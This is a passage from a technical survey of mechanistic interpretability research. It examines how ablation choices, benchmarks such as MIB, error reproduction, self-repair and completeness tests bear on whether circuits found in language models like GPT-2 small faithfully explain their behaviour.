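Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform, so these numbers can differ without any of them being wrong. They demonstrated this on tiny transformers compiled from written programs, so that the mechanisms were known. One of these transformers reports what proportion of the characters so far are x's, and one of its edges carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same on every prompt. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, so the edge seems unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys the information,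 so the edge seems essential. Conmy and colleagues had used an answer key based on zero ablation to test three discovery algorithms that resample or approximate resampling, and the algorithms appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used a key based on resampling and had all three algorithms work on edges, each one recovered the circuit perfectly.

The same reasoning applies to IOI. Under zero ablation, the circuit has to include the components that make the model produce a name at all. Under mean ablation over similar sentences, it only needs the components that distinguish between the names. This explains why the scores differ, but not which one an auditor should use. The auditor wants to understand the model when nothing is ablated, and no replacement value corresponds to that.

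Changing only the ablation can also reverse the ranking of discovery methods, according to *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for circuit research. Each research group's code has its own choice of ablation built in, so faithfulness scores from different papers are not comparable.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

Later in 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, asked how closely published circuits fit the idea that a small subnetwork carries out a task. They devised three strict tests:

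- *Equivalence.* On a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to score above the model as below it. They allowed a probability between 40% and 60%.
- *Independence.* Once the circuit has been knocked out, the performance of the rest of the model should be statistically unrelated to that of the intact model.
- *Minimality.* Every edge in the circuit should matter more than an edge from a randomly added path, which presumably does nothing useful.

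The tests covered six circuits. Two were compiled into their models, and both passed all three tests. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. Of these, a circuit for continuing repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests, and the Docstring circuit passed the minimality test. The IOI circuit failed all three, as did the "greater-than" circuit, which completes a range of years with a later year.

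The equivalence test measures how often the circuit scores higher than the model, but not by how much. A circuit that always scored slightly below the model would fail, while one that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half would pass. So we can't tell from the failures how far the circuits are from the model.

The circuits did better on Shi and colleagues' looser tests. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. When the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, knocking out either circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model. They took this as a warning against judging a circuit only by the damage its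 removal causes.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers who compare discovery methods need to hold these choices fixed. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB, does this by giving every method the same tasks, models and pairs of prompts. The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about objects' colours, and ARC, which consists of school science questions split into an easy and a challenging set. The largest model is Llama 3.1.

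In the circuit localisation track, researchers submit circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, or a ranking from which the benchmark's software cuts them. Plotting $F$ against size gives a curve, and MIB summarises it with two numbers. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best:

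$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(s)\,ds \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - F(s)|\,ds$$

Here $s$ is the share of the model that the circuit keeps. If a method's circuits had $F = 1.5$ at every size, its CPR would be 1.5, higher than a perfect copy of the model would get, but its CMD would be 0.5, which is poor. CPR is useful for finding components that help the model do well. CMD is better for an auditor, who wants to know what the model does, including its mistakes.

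*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which three teams entered eight methods in this track. On hidden test prompts, random circuits had a CMD of around 0.7 in each setting, while the better methods often scored below 0.1. One team discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign when they resampled the data. Its CMD was between 0.01 and 0.08 in eight settings but 0.45 in a ninth, multiple-choice questions on Llama, where plain edge attribution patching scored 0.09. Another team averaged the edge scores of several discovery methods and did best on CPR, with 2.43 for IOI on GPT-2 small. Arad and colleagues saw no clear winner, since the best method seemed to depend on the measure.

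A newer comparison, in *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), shows how far CPR and CMD can diverge. The paper tests its new method, JuntaLearner, against an existing one, MAttr, on twelve combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, but mostly because its circuits overshot, with $F$ above 1. CMD averaged about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for MAttr. These circuits consist of whole heads and MLP layers, so the results aren't directly comparable with those from the competition. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also uses CMD to test its own way of scoring nodes and edges on Llama.

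MIB's other track concerns causal variables, the intermediate quantities that a model might compute on the way to an answer, such as the carried 1 in an addition. Researchers propose a way to read the variable from the model's activations, copy its value from one prompt into the run on another, and count how often the output changes as a simple causal account of the task predicts. One team entered the competition with two methods that apply nonlinear functions to the activations. On Llama, the simpler one averaged 84% accuracy for the continent of a city, up from 75% for the best earlier method. It made no real difference for the carried 1 (53% against 54%). Arad and colleagues caution that a flexible enough nonlinear method can find variables that the model doesn't contain.

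### Whether a higher score means a better circuit

Fixing the procedure makes scores comparable, but a worse circuit could still get a higher score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, 2026) tested this with pairs of circuits of equal size. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on one set of prompts, using KL divergence, and counted how often it gave the same answer as the model on another set. (For the greater-than task, they counted valid years instead.) Across four discovery methods and four tasks, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the second set in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

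These figures are for resampling, and the average loss was only one or two percentage points, which a test set of 100 prompts can't measure very precisely. Results were worse under other ablations. Geng and colleagues made variants of the greater-than circuit by swapping some of its edges, then scored them under zero ablation. The worse variant had the higher faithfulness score in 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of about 26 points.

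They attribute this to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit still run normally during the test, but some of their inputs come from ablated components, which creates conditions that never arise in the intact model. A circuit may score well because it works well under those conditions. To check this, they took 100 misranked pairs and searched for ablated connections where restoring the intact model's signals would correct the ranking, without changing either circuit. They succeeded for 96 pairs, on new prompts as well as on those used for the search. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough. The search could try up to 50 sets of connections for each pair, which makes success easier, but the result is still direct evidence that a circuit's score depends partly on its ablated surroundings. Resampling did not prevent the problem.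 Although every replacement value came from a real prompt, 49 of the 50 misrankings under resampling could be reversed in this way.

Geng and colleagues compared circuits with the model's own answers, right or wrong, and the published IOI circuit matched 99% of them. But Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small made only 884 errors on 100,000 IOI prompts, so a procedure that always named the right person would match 99.1% of the model's answers without reproducing any of its errors.

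### The model's own mistakes

A developer debugging a wrong answer can't learn what went wrong from a circuit that gets the answer right. Zhang and colleagues therefore separated the prompts that the intact model gets right from those it gets wrong, and measured the circuit's agreement with the model on each group. They counted an error as reproduced only if the circuit gave the same wrong answer as the model.

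The IOI test covered the hand-found circuit and circuits from three automated methods: ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning, which learns by gradient descent which edges to keep. Under mean ablation, these circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors.

| IOI circuit | Size | $F$ (mean ablation) | Errors reproduced (mean ablation) | $F$ (resampling) | Errors reproduced (resampling) |
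|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 0.956 | 15.2% | 0.644 | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 11.8% | 0.887 | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 41.7% | 0.905 | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 11.4% | 1.002 | 17.6% |

Since IOI has only two candidate answers, a coin toss would reproduce half of the model's errors. Under mean ablation, all four circuits do worse than that, picking the correct name on most of the prompts the model gets wrong. This problem isn't visible in the faithfulness scores. The hand-found circuit has a nearly perfect score of 0.956 but reproduces fewer than one in six of the errors.

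The circuits reproduce more of the model's errors under resample ablation, but part of the improvement may come from the circuits becoming less reliable. The hand-found circuit's agreement with correct answers fell to 91.2%. The circuit found by EAP-IG reproduced the most errors under both ablations, and it contains a fifth of all the edges in GPT-2 small.

The objective in all three automated methods was to match the model's full output distribution rather than the correct answers, including on prompts where the model was wrong. But this objective is averaged over prompts, and the model gets more than 99% of IOI prompts right.

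Results on other tasks are more mixed. The Docstring model gets 35% of prompts wrong. Under mean ablation, its hand-found circuit has an $F$ of 1.017 but reproduces 77.1% of the model's correct answers and 35.8% of its errors. An EAP-IG circuit for the same model reproduces 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct answers, so circuits don't always reproduce errors less often than correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues also tested EAP-IG circuits in six settings from MIB. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on the harder ARC questions, the summary scores were close to ideal (CPR 1.00, CMD 0.05). But a circuit with 1% of the model's edges reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct choices and 54.4% of its wrong ones.

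### Two influences that the IOI circuit leaves out

To find what the hand-found circuit was missing, Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 pairs of an attention head and a token position for additions that would make the circuit reproduce the model's errors. They chose 63. On 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%. Agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Because correct answers are so much more common, this small drop meant that the circuit reproduced 106 fewer of them, compared with 137 more errors.

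Two controls suggest that these particular additions mattered. Random extensions with a similar structure reproduced 17% to 41% of the errors. Raising the score of the repeated name by enough to lose as many correct answers as the additions did reproduced 20%. The extended circuit also did better than the original under resampling, on both errors and correct answers.

The researchers then traced how the additions produced the 137 recovered errors and found two routes. The first starts from the sentence's object. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the right answer is Sara, but GPT-2 small gives Courtney a higher probability. The S-inhibition heads normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. However, some of the restored heads carry information about the object, in this case the bone, and this changes what the S-inhibition heads pick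 up from the repeated name. The name movers then attend more to "Courtney" and copy it.

Three experiments support this explanation:

1. The researchers inserted only the altered S-inhibition signal into the queries of the original circuit's name movers. The circuit then chose the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts.
2. In the extended circuit, they replaced the information about the object with what the same heads would have carried if the object had been "snack". The right answer returned on 107 prompts.
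3. They repeated this replacement while holding the outputs of the S-inhibition heads fixed. Of the 107 corrections, 68 disappeared.

The choice of object often decides whether the model gets the name right, and much of this effect passes through the S-inhibition heads. Zhang and colleagues don't know which property of the object is responsible.

The second route starts at the correct name. Five heads in the first layer write to the residual stream there, and later MLP layers transform the result. Two of the five, 0.1 and 0.10, already belong to the published circuit as duplicate token heads, but only at the second mention of the repeated name. Their output at the correct name changes the keys that later heads use to find it. The name movers then retrieve the name less strongly, and the negative name movers, which lower its score, retrieve it more strongly. When the researchers copied only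 these keys into the original circuit, it reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Copying keys from any other position reproduced none.

On both routes, the heads that finally produce the wrong name are ones that Wang and colleagues had already identified, but their circuit left out some of the information that reaches those heads. Their account of what name movers do still holds, but a developer who wanted to know why the model predicted Courtney would have found nothing in the circuit about bones. The fuller account is much less compact, with 63 additions to the original 26 heads, and it still misses a quarter of the errors.

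### How much the missing errors matter

The gap on IOI may arise partly because errors are rare. A component that matters only on the 0.9% of prompts the model gets wrong contributes almost nothing to an average, so a method that removes components with little average effect will tend to remove it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by rerunning ACDC with half of the total weight on errors. Error reproduction rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. A discovery set with equal numbers of errors and correct answers had a similar effect. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, since the gap also appears for Gemma on ARC, where 38% of the prompts used to find the circuit were errors.

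A more serious qualification is that models may make many of their errors by small margins, where a slight difference between circuit and model can change the answer. To compare fairly, Zhang and colleagues paired each error, where they could, with a correct answer whose margin was within 0.1 logits of the error's. For the hand-found IOI circuit under mean ablation, this made little difference to the gap between matched correct answers and matched errors. The circuit matched 94.9% of the close correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. For EAP-IG, the gap narrowed from 57 to 40 percentage points.

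On ARC the matching made a bigger difference. With 2% of Llama's edges, the circuit for the harder questions reproduced 80.0% of all the model's correct answers, but only 46.7% of the close ones and 54.9% of the errors. That circuit is therefore unreliable on close calls in general and has no special difficulty with mistakes. For Gemma on the easier questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained after matching at several circuit sizes. The evidence that circuits systematically miss errors is therefore strongest for IOI, a toy task on a small model, and weaker for the larger models, which are closer to what an auditor would examine.

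Reproducing a model's error doesn't show that a circuit captures the error's cause. Zhang and colleagues made IOI circuits reproduce more errors by taking the replacement values from prompts that the model gets wrong. But adding a constant to the score of the repeated name worked at least as well, and a constant can't explain why the model fails on one sentence and not another. They regard reproducing errors as a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit.

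Wang and colleagues wanted to explain how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object, and an explanation of that ability can reasonably leave out some of what interferes with it. Leaving it out is a problem for debugging, where the interference may be exactly what the developer needs to find. *Failure by Interference* (2025) describes several language models that make mistakes when closing brackets because faulty mechanisms overshadow sound ones. The usual search for circuits is poorly suited to finding such failures because it starts from prompts on which the model succeeds. The researchers did not look for a circuit for any version of the bracket task that a model never got right, because activation patching had no correct behaviour to trace.

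## Self-repair: what a model does when part of a circuit is removed

When researchers ablate a component of the circuit, rather than everything outside the circuit as in a faithfulness test, the model's performance often drops much less than the component seemed to contribute, because other parts of the model make up some of the loss. This is called self-repair, and it means that an auditor can't judge a component's importance by the damage from removing it alone.

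### The gap between two measurements

A component's direct effect is what it writes straight to the output. Researchers calculate it by passing the component's output through the final matrix while holding the rest of the model fixed. Ablation measures the total effect, which also includes how the component changes what later components do.

If no later part of the model responded to the component, ablating it would lower the right token's logit by exactly its direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the departure from this expectation:

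$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit under ablation, and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the component's own direct effect. Suppose an attention head contributes 0.5 to the logit, and the logit falls by only 0.2 when ablation removes that contribution. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In this example, a value above 0.5 would mean the correct token's logit is higher without the head. A negative value would mean later components work worse without the head, which Rushing and Nanda treat as breakage.

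### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues noticed self-repair while checking that they had found all the name movers in the IOI circuit. When they knocked out all three at once, they were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated path patching on the damaged model and selected the eight heads with the largest direct influence on the logit difference, which they named backup name movers. Four closely resembled the regular name movers. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, one mostly copied the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

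The name "backup" fits some of these heads poorly. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as two of the name movers and one layer before the third, so the name movers' outputs can't reach them, and their own outputs are identical before and after the knockout. They are on the list because Wang and colleagues ranked heads by their influence after the knockout, whether or not it had grown.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which trains it to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output with those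 it produced on 15 other prompts.

"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since ablation also deprives later layers of information. In the paper's examples, ablating one attention layer made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more to the answer, while most other attention layers hardly changed. The name refers to the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

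They also found that some late MLP layers lower the score of the model's favourite token. When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer that promoted this token, the MLP layers lowered it less. They called the lowering erasure, and used a toy model to show why it is easy to confuse with a real replacement. Suppose that a layer writes $x$, which is normally equal to some value $u$, and that the output is $y = x + f$, where $f$ is what later layers add. Ablation sets $x$ to zero. It leaves $y$ unchanged in both of these cases:

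$$f = -x \qquad\text{or}\qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the erasure case on the left, the later layers always cancel $x$, so $y$ is zero. On the right, the later layers add nothing until the earlier layer fails, and then supply the missing value.

Chinchilla showed a mixture of the two patterns. McGrath and colleagues measured the combined response by adding up the changes in direct effect in all later layers. After ablations around the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92% of the variance. Almost all of the response at that layer came from MLP layers erasing less. After ablations in earlier layers, changes in attention played a larger part.

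The experiment ruled out dropout as a general explanation. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training itself may occasionally break components and so favour networks that can do without them.

### From copied names to ordinary text

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a more specific mechanism in GPT-2 small. Head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit, suppresses the token the model is currently predicting, such as "Mary" on an IOI sentence. When researchers ablate the name movers, the head has less to suppress, so part of the lost score returns even though no other head has started to copy names. Cody Rushing, a co-author, had independently identified copy suppression in backup behaviour.

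This explained only part of the backup behaviour, and only on IOI, so Rushing and Nanda looked at ordinary text. They ablated individual heads in several Pythia and GPT-2 models and in the 7-billion-parameter Llama, replacing each head's output with what that head produced on unrelated text. They used up to a million tokens from The Pile, the Pythia models' training data. Because most heads matter on few tokens, they focused on the 2% where a head had its largest direct effect.

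Many heads in the later layers of these models showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and very uneven. Ablating the same head could barely lower the correct token's score in one case and lower it by the head's whole direct effect in another. On some tokens, removing a helpful head raised the correct token's score. One head in Pythia-410M had a considerable direct effect, but that effect had no clear relation to the damage from ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single mechanism.

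### Rescaling

One source of self-repair requires no response from any later head or neuron. Just before the final matrix, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length, in a step called LayerNorm (some models use a close relative, RMSNorm). Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after ablation, and nothing else responds, the change in the right token's logit is

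$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. A change of only 2% in the divisor produces 0.19 of self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda checked this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, which they chose because it showed the effect well. Among the tokens where the head mattered most, the divisor shrank on 91% under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Attention and MLPs run in parallel within each Pythia layer, so no attention or MLP layer takes a last-layer head's output as input, and any self-repair has to come from the normalisation.

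They estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, across many layers. They used only the tokens with the largest direct effects and capped each token's share between 0% and 100%, because uncapped shares took extreme values. They acknowledge that the average may partly reflect rescaling exceeding the whole direct effect in 30% of cases. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. The experiments show convincingly that rescaling occurs, but the percentage is only a rough measure of its size.

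### Neurons that erase less

Rushing and Nanda also traced self-repair to individual neurons that perform the erasure McGrath and colleagues had seen in whole layers. If an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, removing the early component also removes the subtraction. The logit falls by only $0.3x$, although the component's direct effect was $x$. Rushing and Nanda call this loss of erasure "anti-erasure".

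In one experiment, researchers ablated a head just before the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M and examined the tokens where that layer repaired the most. On many of them, the neuron that repaired the most had been lowering the correct next token's score in the intact model, and it lowered it less after the ablation. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. In Llama, the strongest of the layer's 11,008 neurons alone made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

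But the strongest neurons varied from prompt to prompt. In the Pythia experiment, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the examined tokens. Roughly 40% of the neurons in the final layer also shifted slightly, in directions that partly cancelled out, so the few strong neurons are only part of what happens in the MLP layers.

### Dormant backups or constant opposition

Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair served a purpose in the model. After finding the effect of rescaling, they suggested that many cases might be side effects of pushing a model into states it does not normally reach. They still considered it possible that some components are backups that become active after the damage.

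Self-repair may be connected with the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that the residual stream carries an estimate of the answer and each layer reduces the remaining error. On this view, several heads might be able to copy a name. The earliest one copies it and cancels the signal that a name needs copying. If researchers remove that head, the signal remains and a later head copies the name instead.

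Some of their evidence fits the hypothesis. On more general text, the backup name movers copy names even without ablation. When Rushing and Nanda fed the backups the residual stream that the regular name movers read, the backups began to copy names on IOI as well. But they had the impression that previous token heads and induction heads are not repaired, which would mean the hypothesis can't apply to every kind of head.

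Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that seem to compensate for an ablated component were already opposing it in the intact model. On their account, the ablation merely ends this opposition and does not start any new process.

A toy case shows why deletion can't settle the matter. Suppose a core component writes 1.0 towards the right answer, and a later unit always writes −0.4 times whatever the core writes. The intact model has a margin of 0.6. Deleting the core brings both contributions to zero, so the model loses 0.6, although the core's direct effect was 1.0. The formula for self-repair gives −0.6 − (−1.0) = 0.4, yet nothing has switched on. Now suppose that the later unit is a dormant backup instead, which writes nothing until the core has almost disappeared and then writes 0.4:

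| Core writes | Constant opponent writes | Margin | Dormant backup writes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (intact) | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 (deleted) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Deletion causes a loss of 0.6 and self-repair of 0.4 in both cases. An experimenter can tell the two units apart by observing them in the intact model or by weakening the core gradually. When the core is at half strength, the opponent's opposition has already fallen by half, while the backup has not yet started to act.

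### Giving the core a dose

Ahmad and colleagues studied gradual weakening in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judged simple statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The researchers kept only the pairs in which a model judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. In each model they found a core of one or two neurons. Replacing these neurons' values with those from the partner statement cut the margin between the right and wrong verdicts by 53% to 57%.

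The dose $\lambda$ places every possible value of a core neuron on one scale. If the neuron's activation is $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, then

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal value. At 0 its value is halfway between its values on the two statements and carries no information about which is true, and at −1 it has its value on the other statement. If a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, the halfway point is 3, and zero ablation corresponds to $\lambda = -1.5$. Zero ablation therefore does more than remove the information, because it pushes the neuron further towards "false" than the false statement does.

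To measure what a later unit $r$ contributes at a given dose, they proceed in three steps:

1. Set the core to dose $\lambda$ on one statement and to the mirror-image value on its partner, then record the margin for the right verdict on the first statement.
2. Run the first statement again with the core at the same dose, but give $r$ the activation it had on the partner in step 1.
3. Subtract the new margin from the old one. The difference is $E_r$, which is positive if $r$ was supporting the right verdict and negative if it was opposing it.

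They then fit a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ shows how the unit's contribution depends on the core. The term $\text{own}_r$ is what the unit contributes through other routes, and it has one value for true statements and another for false ones. A unit with a negative slope, called a counterweight, works against the core's signal, so deleting the core increases the unit's contribution, which looks like repair. A unit with a positive slope, called a relay, passes the signal on, so deleting the core reduces the unit's contribution and adds to the damage.

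One main example is a neuron in layer 38 of Gemma whose output promotes the word "wrong". Its slope is −0.73. On true statements, its measured contribution was −1.42 in the intact model and +0.47 with the core reversed. The neuron opposes the core in both cases. Its contribution changes sign because the reversed core pushes towards the incorrect verdict, so opposing it supports the correct one.

### How much the straight line explains

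Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later units whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "fake". For 68 of them the slope was reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. They selected the units by vocabulary, so this proportion doesn't estimate how common counterweights are in these models. A slope can also be reliably different from zero but small. Llama's strongest counterweight has a slope of only −0.03, in a model whose margin is around 4.

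They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. The held-out $R^2$, the share of variation that the lines predicted, ranged from 0.65 to 0.91 across models. But the test doses lie between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve would do well there. A quadratic curve through the three fitted points had about a sixth of the straight line's squared error. Even the Gemma neuron departs visibly from its line, which predicts a contribution of −1.06 to intact true statements, compared with a measured value of −1.42. The experiment shows that the response is gradual and that a line describes it roughly.

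A gradual rise in a unit's average response is weaker evidence against dormant backups than it looks, because the fits use averages over hundreds of statements. If the unit switched on abruptly for each statement, but at a different dose each time, its average response would also rise gradually.

Looking only at the intact model doesn't settle every case either. A unit with $\text{own}_r = 0.4$ and $\gamma_r = -0.4$ contributes nothing at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.4 at $\lambda = 0$, just like the dormant backup in the toy example. The argument for constant opposition is strongest for units like the Gemma neuron, which clearly oppose the right verdict before any intervention, and weaker for units whose contribution starts near zero.

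The account also holds only over a limited range of doses, so it covers only some of the ablations it is supposed to explain. Beyond $\lambda = -1$, most responses level off, and only ten of the 68 units stay on their lines. Ordinary ablations regularly go outside the range in which the lines hold. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the reference set is balanced, but on individual pairs in this task the dose was as large as 5.1 in either direction, because a small difference between the two activations makes the dose large.

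Giving a true/false verdict is also an unusually convenient task, because the model answers with one of two words and every prompt has an obvious opposite. The passages of ordinary text that Rushing and Nanda used have no such opposite, so the dose isn't defined for them without further choices. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that some of the apparent noise in earlier studies came from replacement prompts delivering different doses. That is plausible, but they did not test it on ordinary text, where the neurons that do the repair vary from prompt to prompt.

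### The IOI heads that don't fit

Ahmad and colleagues also tried the method on IOI, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and 300 pairs of sentences in which the two names swap positions. Ten heads in layers 10 and 11 can respond to this core. Nine belong to the published circuit. The tenth is head 11.6, which Ahmad and colleagues label a backup name mover, although it isn't one of the eight that Wang and colleagues identified.

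Seven of the ten heads followed a line, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had a slope of −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Most of the opposition on IOI therefore comes from the head whose copy suppression McDougall and colleagues had already described. The other six are name mover 10.0 and five of the heads labelled as backups. The result for these six is newer because it suggests that a backup can depend on the name movers before anyone removes them. But their slopes are small, and the count of seven depends on how the analysis is done. All ten heads passed under the convention used for the true/false task. When Ahmad and colleagues left out the intact dose, two of the ten failed, and a head in layer 8, which the core can't reach, passed.

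Of the three heads that did not follow the law, 11.10 had a curved response. It is the other negative name mover and receives the core's signal largely through head 10.7. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled head 10.7 along with the core, the curve straightened ($R^2$ rose from 0.41 to 0.97) and the slope nearly quadrupled. This explains the exception, but it also shows that a head's slope depends on which other components are free to respond, and in an ordinary ablation all of them are.

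Heads 10.1 and 10.6 hardly responded at any dose, although both are listed as backups. Like heads 9.0 and 9.7, they may have had an influence all along that only became noticeable once the name movers were removed. Or they may respond to something that the dose does not vary. Any replacement value for a neuron falls somewhere on the scale because its activation is a single number, but an attention head writes a vector, so an average or unrelated output can lie far from the line between its "Mary" output and its "John" output.

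At every dose between 1 and −1, the core still writes some mixture of the two names. A backup head that responds to whether any name has arrived would respond similarly across these doses, but it could respond strongly to a full ablation. The iterative inference hypothesis proposes this kind of signal, so the two flat heads don't refute it. Ahmad and colleagues say their results don't rule out components that are inactive in the intact model and start only under ablation.

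### Two estimates of rescaling

Ahmad and colleagues report that rescaling explains at most 4.5% of the effect they measured, compared with Rushing and Nanda's figure of about 30%. The two percentages have different denominators: the 30% is a share of the direct effect of an ablated head, while the 4.5% is a share of the change in one neuron's contribution. Ahmad and colleagues examined one strongly responding neuron in each of three models, and the 4.5% maximum came from Qwen at $\lambda = -7$, far outside the range of the fitted lines. At $\lambda = -1$ the largest share was 0.6%.

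The experiments also affect the residual stream differently. Removing a head's output tends to reduce the stream's norm, which makes the remaining contributions grow. Reversing a neuron replaces its value with another, so the norm changes much less and can even increase. The effect of rescaling also depends on the measure used. Rescaling multiplies all logits by the same factor, so a factor of 1.02 adds 0.2 to a logit of 10 but only 0.07 to an IOI margin of 3.56.

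The lower estimate therefore doesn't contradict the higher one, and Ahmad and colleagues state that their check does not apply to deletion. But they also present the coupling between components as the single explanation of self-repair. The last-layer heads in Pythia are a clear exception, because they show self-repair even though no later component could have opposed them. Rescaling is consistent with the broader idea that self-repair can be passive, since it happens automatically whenever the length of the stream changes.

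### What this means for finding circuits

The amount of self-repair matters more than its cause when deciding which components belong in a circuit. Rushing and Nanda argue that ablation will often identify the important components even if it understates their importance, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Mistakes are more likely among borderline components. But they warn that repair may be complete on the narrow sets of prompts that circuit researchers generally use. For example, removing all three name movers caused a 5% loss on IOI. McGrath and colleagues add that the model is more likely to compensate when more important components are ablated, so an algorithm that ranks components by the damage their removal causes may misjudge the ones that matter most.

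The cause of self-repair matters for predicting what a removal will do. A counterweight is already active in the intact model, so researchers can look for it in advance. Ahmad and colleagues calculated, from the weights alone, how closely what the core writes matches what a later unit reads. This match correlated with the strength of the coupling (0.55 to 0.82 across the four models), but it does not show whether the unit is a counterweight or a relay, and it predicts the unit's effect in the intact model about as well as it predicts the coupling. Measurements of the intact model's activity may not reveal a truly dormant backup, so researchers have to remove the primary components before they search for one, as a recent method called conditional co-ablation does.

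## Completeness: finding the pathways that matter after a removal

A completeness test removes the same components from a circuit and from the full model, then compares the effects. If the circuit is complete, it loses about as much of its margin as the model does. This differs from a faithfulness test, which removes everything outside the circuit, and from a self-repair experiment, which removes something inside it. An auditor needs completeness whenever a conclusion must still hold after the model changes, because a faithful circuit can leave out components that matter only after the change.

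Wang and colleagues proposed the criterion for their IOI circuit. If $F$ is the average margin, $M$ the model and $C$ the circuit, they want the gap

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

to be small for every set $K$ of components in the circuit. They illustrate the need for it with a model that has two identical paths to the answer, either of which is enough. One path alone reproduces the model's behaviour perfectly, so it passes any faithfulness test. But if researchers remove that path, the circuit has nothing left, while the model carries on with the other one.

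A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets $K$, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. Random sets and whole groups of heads produced small gaps. A greedy search, which added heads to $K$ one at a time to make the gap as wide as possible, found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact margin, so the circuit fails the strict version of the completeness test. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups in no pattern that the researchers could interpret.

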